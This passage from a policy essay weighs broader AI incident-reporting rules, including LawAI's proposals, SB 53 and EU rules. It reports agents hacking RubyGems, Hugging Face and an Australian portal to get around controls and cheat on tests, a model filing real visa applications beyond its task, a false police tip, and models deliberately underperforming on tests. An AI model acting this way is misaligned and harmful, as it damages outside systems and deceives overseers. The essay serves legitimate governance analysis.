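|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | No | Yes, as a cyberattack | Yes |
| German wiki | Probably not | Probably, if using the wiki got around a control | Probably, since even implicit limits on a task count |
| Australian portal | No | Yes, as a cyberattack | Yes |
| Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | Yes, as a cyberattack and for getting around controls | Yes |

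Under LawAI's definition, three incidents would be clearly reportable instead of none, and the wiki incident would probably be a fourth. With that definition and California's current deadline of 15 days from discovery, the state would have heard about the Australian breach by about the end of August, more than a week before OpenAI emailed the Australian government.

An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October shows how the two new definitions differ. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. This looks like a control incident under the federal definition, but it is doubtful under LawAI's, because filling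 in a public form isn't a cyberattack and there may have been no control to get around.

Neither definition clearly covers a model that deliberately does badly on a test, which is part of the fifth test risk. LawAI would also require reports of near misses and of anything else the developer considers material to public safety, public health or national security. These reports could cover such a model, but only if the developer noticed the behavior and thought it mattered.

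The main drawback is the number of reports. Suppose a company's agents do 10 million tasks a month and get around some restriction in one task out of 10,000. If every case counted, the company would file 1,000 reports a month. At two hours each, California would need 12 or 13 full-time officials to read the reports from this company alone. The word "significant" in the federal definition would reduce the number of reports, but the company would again have to judge which cases count.

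Arnold and Llerena suggested less burdensome arrangements, such as periodic reports, combined figures for several events, and a short notice followed by details later. The company could put 990 trivial cases in a monthly table and report individually on the ten that affected someone else's systems.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. Hoefer described a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, which was fairly quick counting from discovery, but the police complained of a delay of about two months. LawAI would therefore add a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures. If a company with thousands of agents reports nothing for a year, officials should ask how it monitors them.

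### Internal models and whole companies

Covering internal deployment would be the hardest repair for content and product regulators, because they would have to supervise companies that have offered the public nothing, and their staff know little about training runs. Capability laws can cover it more easily, but Arnold and Llerena warned that if reporting depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, a company can reduce what it has to report by assessing less. LawAI proposes replacing California's summaries of internal-use risk with quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk, and requiring an update within 24 hours if a risk rises well above the level last reported.

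The count of three or four incidents depends on a further amendment, because the main model at Hugging Face may have been below California's compute threshold. LawAI would require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their foundation models, including those still in training. A company would still need at least one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer.

In the Carnegie paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed dropping the model threshold altogether and regulating large companies at the frontier of AI, identified by something like their yearly spending on AI research or computing. Leicht's case for regulating inputs supports a similar approach.

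They argued that training compute was already a poor guide to danger in 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and maths, but its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Compute is also hard to count. It is unclear whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts. It is also unclear whether a covered model's legal duties extend to a small model built with a more efficient design that the covered model invented. The second question was fairly speculative in 2025, but AI now does a growing share of AI research.

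Entity-based regulation suits incident reports particularly well. The Hugging Face agents cooperated and ran on more than one model, so a reporting duty on OpenAI as a company avoids an argument over which model did what.

A spending threshold has its own gaps. A threshold of $1 billion a year would cover a company that spends $3 billion on many medium-sized models, which California's present law would miss. It would not cover a start-up that spends $200 million and copies a stronger model's abilities by distillation. It would also cover a rich company whose models were harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at only five to ten, so officials could review the list by hand every year. A serious incident at a company just below the threshold would suggest that the threshold was in the wrong place.

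### New categories and the power to investigate

The California order asked for a definition that covered recently reported incidents, but a definition fitted too closely to the incidents of summer 2026 may miss those of 2028. LawAI proposes letting California's Office of Emergency Services add new kinds of incident by regulation, without waiting for the legislature. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that such a power could also be used to remove kinds of incident, since some events stop being informative once everyone understands them.

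The power to add categories could suit any frame, and China's internet regulator already works through standards that its experts revise. But the power gives unelected officials more say over what companies must do, and companies can't plan as far ahead. The legislature could limit it to events that bear on catastrophic risk and make each new category expire unless officials renew it. A list that grows every year suggests that officials are adding categories to look careful.

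The power to investigate matters more. A California report can consist of little more than a date and a short description. An official who reads that an agent "accessed an external server" can't tell whether the test environment was poorly secured or the model was unusually persistent, and the two call for different responses. LawAI proposes letting the Office of Emergency Services demand records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to keep the evidence for five years.

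Courts and consumer-protection agencies already have powers of this kind, so the gap is mainly in capability laws. The EU can demand documents and test models, but GovAI noted that the EU's reporting rules don't require an independent investigation of an incident. Qualified investigators are hard to find. A few dozen people may be able to reconstruct what a thousand cooperating AI agents did, and AI companies can pay them far more than a state agency can. An agency that has the power to investigate but publishes no findings after a major incident probably lacks the staff.

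### Sharing reports and protecting those who make them

Different authorities may each hold part of the information about an incident. In the RubyGems case, the library's security team saw an attack but didn't know who was behind it, while any record of the agents' instructions would have been at OpenAI. If a cybersecurity agency had received the security team's account and an AI office had received OpenAI's, they could have worked out who was behind the attack by comparing dates.

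Sharing is therefore most useful between authorities that work with different frames. California's SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government and some state agencies, but doesn't authorise them to warn other developers or share the summaries of internal-use risk. LawAI would let officials warn developers in confidence. It would also replace the summaries and let officials share the replacements with other governments in the United States, but its list of recipients doesn't include foreign governments or victims. California could have learned of the Australian breach in August and still had no clear authority to tell Australia directly. The EU has an advantage here because its Act allows confidential sharing with non-EU countries that have made suitable agreements.

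Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker. A practical test is whether the organisations that could fix a weakness learn of it in time.

Companies also have reasons to stay vague. As Hoefer noted, a candid report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor exactly what a company knew and when. Aviation deals with this through safe harbours, which protect people from sanctions when they report a mistake. GovAI recommends pilot schemes for AI. LawAI suggests a milder version for Europe, in which the AI Office would presume good faith from companies that report all their incidents. The EU's Code already says that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

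Safe harbours suit capability laws, which depend on information about rare events, but they conflict with product liability. The father injured by the faulty home agent needs the company's records to win compensation, and the threat of paying him gives the company a reason to be careful. A sensible compromise would stop officials from using the report itself to punish the company, but leave the underlying logs available to courts and victims. It would also exclude late or misleading reports. If the same company reported the same failure three times without fixing it, the protection would in effect be permitting the failure.

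### What governments have adopted

California's new definition is still a proposal. On 18 November, Governor Newsom published recommendations for wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar "kill switch" two years earlier.

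Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reported on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom planned another order so that agencies could prepare before any of the bills passed. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting", but that could mean anything from LawAI's list to a longer form. Part of the system for independent checks is already law, and California must publish its criteria for approving safety verifiers by May 2027.

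A White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reported that the task force assigned a senior defence official to design the process. But the agencies' guidance is voluntary, so no statute backed the requirement. A channel run by the defence department may also attract more reports of hacks and stolen models than of agents that misbehaved without breaking into anything.

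### Objections to widening

Some critics doubt that the danger justifies the effort. One review from October 2026 found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible and warned against diverting attention from measurable harms. The four incidents don't refute this, since agents that hack a company to cheat on a test are very different from agents that nobody can stop. But incident reports are a low-effort way to find out who is right. If several years of reports show that such episodes rarely progress towards serious harm, the sceptics will have much better evidence than they have now.

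The critics' worry about diverted attention is reasonable, and any diversion would be visible in staff lists and caseloads. If an attorney general's office opened an AI incident unit and the office's investigations of fraud or unsafe companion chatbots then fell by a third, that would support the critics' concern.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), take the risks more seriously but call societal resilience the most neglected defence. By their reasoning, money spent on making RubyGems more resilient might do more good than a report about the agents that attacked it, since it would also help against human attackers. This is a strong argument about priorities but a weaker one against reporting, because defenders need to know what they are defending against. A reporting scheme does not improve resilience if it produces more reports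 but software maintainers and hospitals never hear about the weaknesses reported.

Others value the restraint of California's SB 53. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's clear scope, though it concedes that a fixed compute threshold can stop matching the capability it was meant to capture. A narrow law is easier to pass and cheaper to comply with, and a wider one could lose the support of companies that accepted the narrow version. But SB 53's narrow definition has left the state without a mandatory report on the best-known AI incident of the year. Under a narrow law, new information should come from the companies it covers, and SB 53 let those companies decide how much to disclose.

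The most serious objection is that a longer list can add paperwork without adding the capacity to review it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that regulating too broadly could divert scarce expertise from the most worrying risks. In the Carnegie report on SB 53, Scott Singer and colleagues identified how incident information is triaged as one of the choices that will shape California's regime for years. An agency with two analysts might learn less from 1,000 reports than from ten, because with 1,000 it would have no time to ask questions about any of them.

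Outsiders can easily miss this failure because an annual total of reports looks like progress. A better measure is how many reports led the agency to ask a follow-up question, and how many of those questions led a company to change something. An agency that can't provide these counts should probably hire an analyst before it adds another category.
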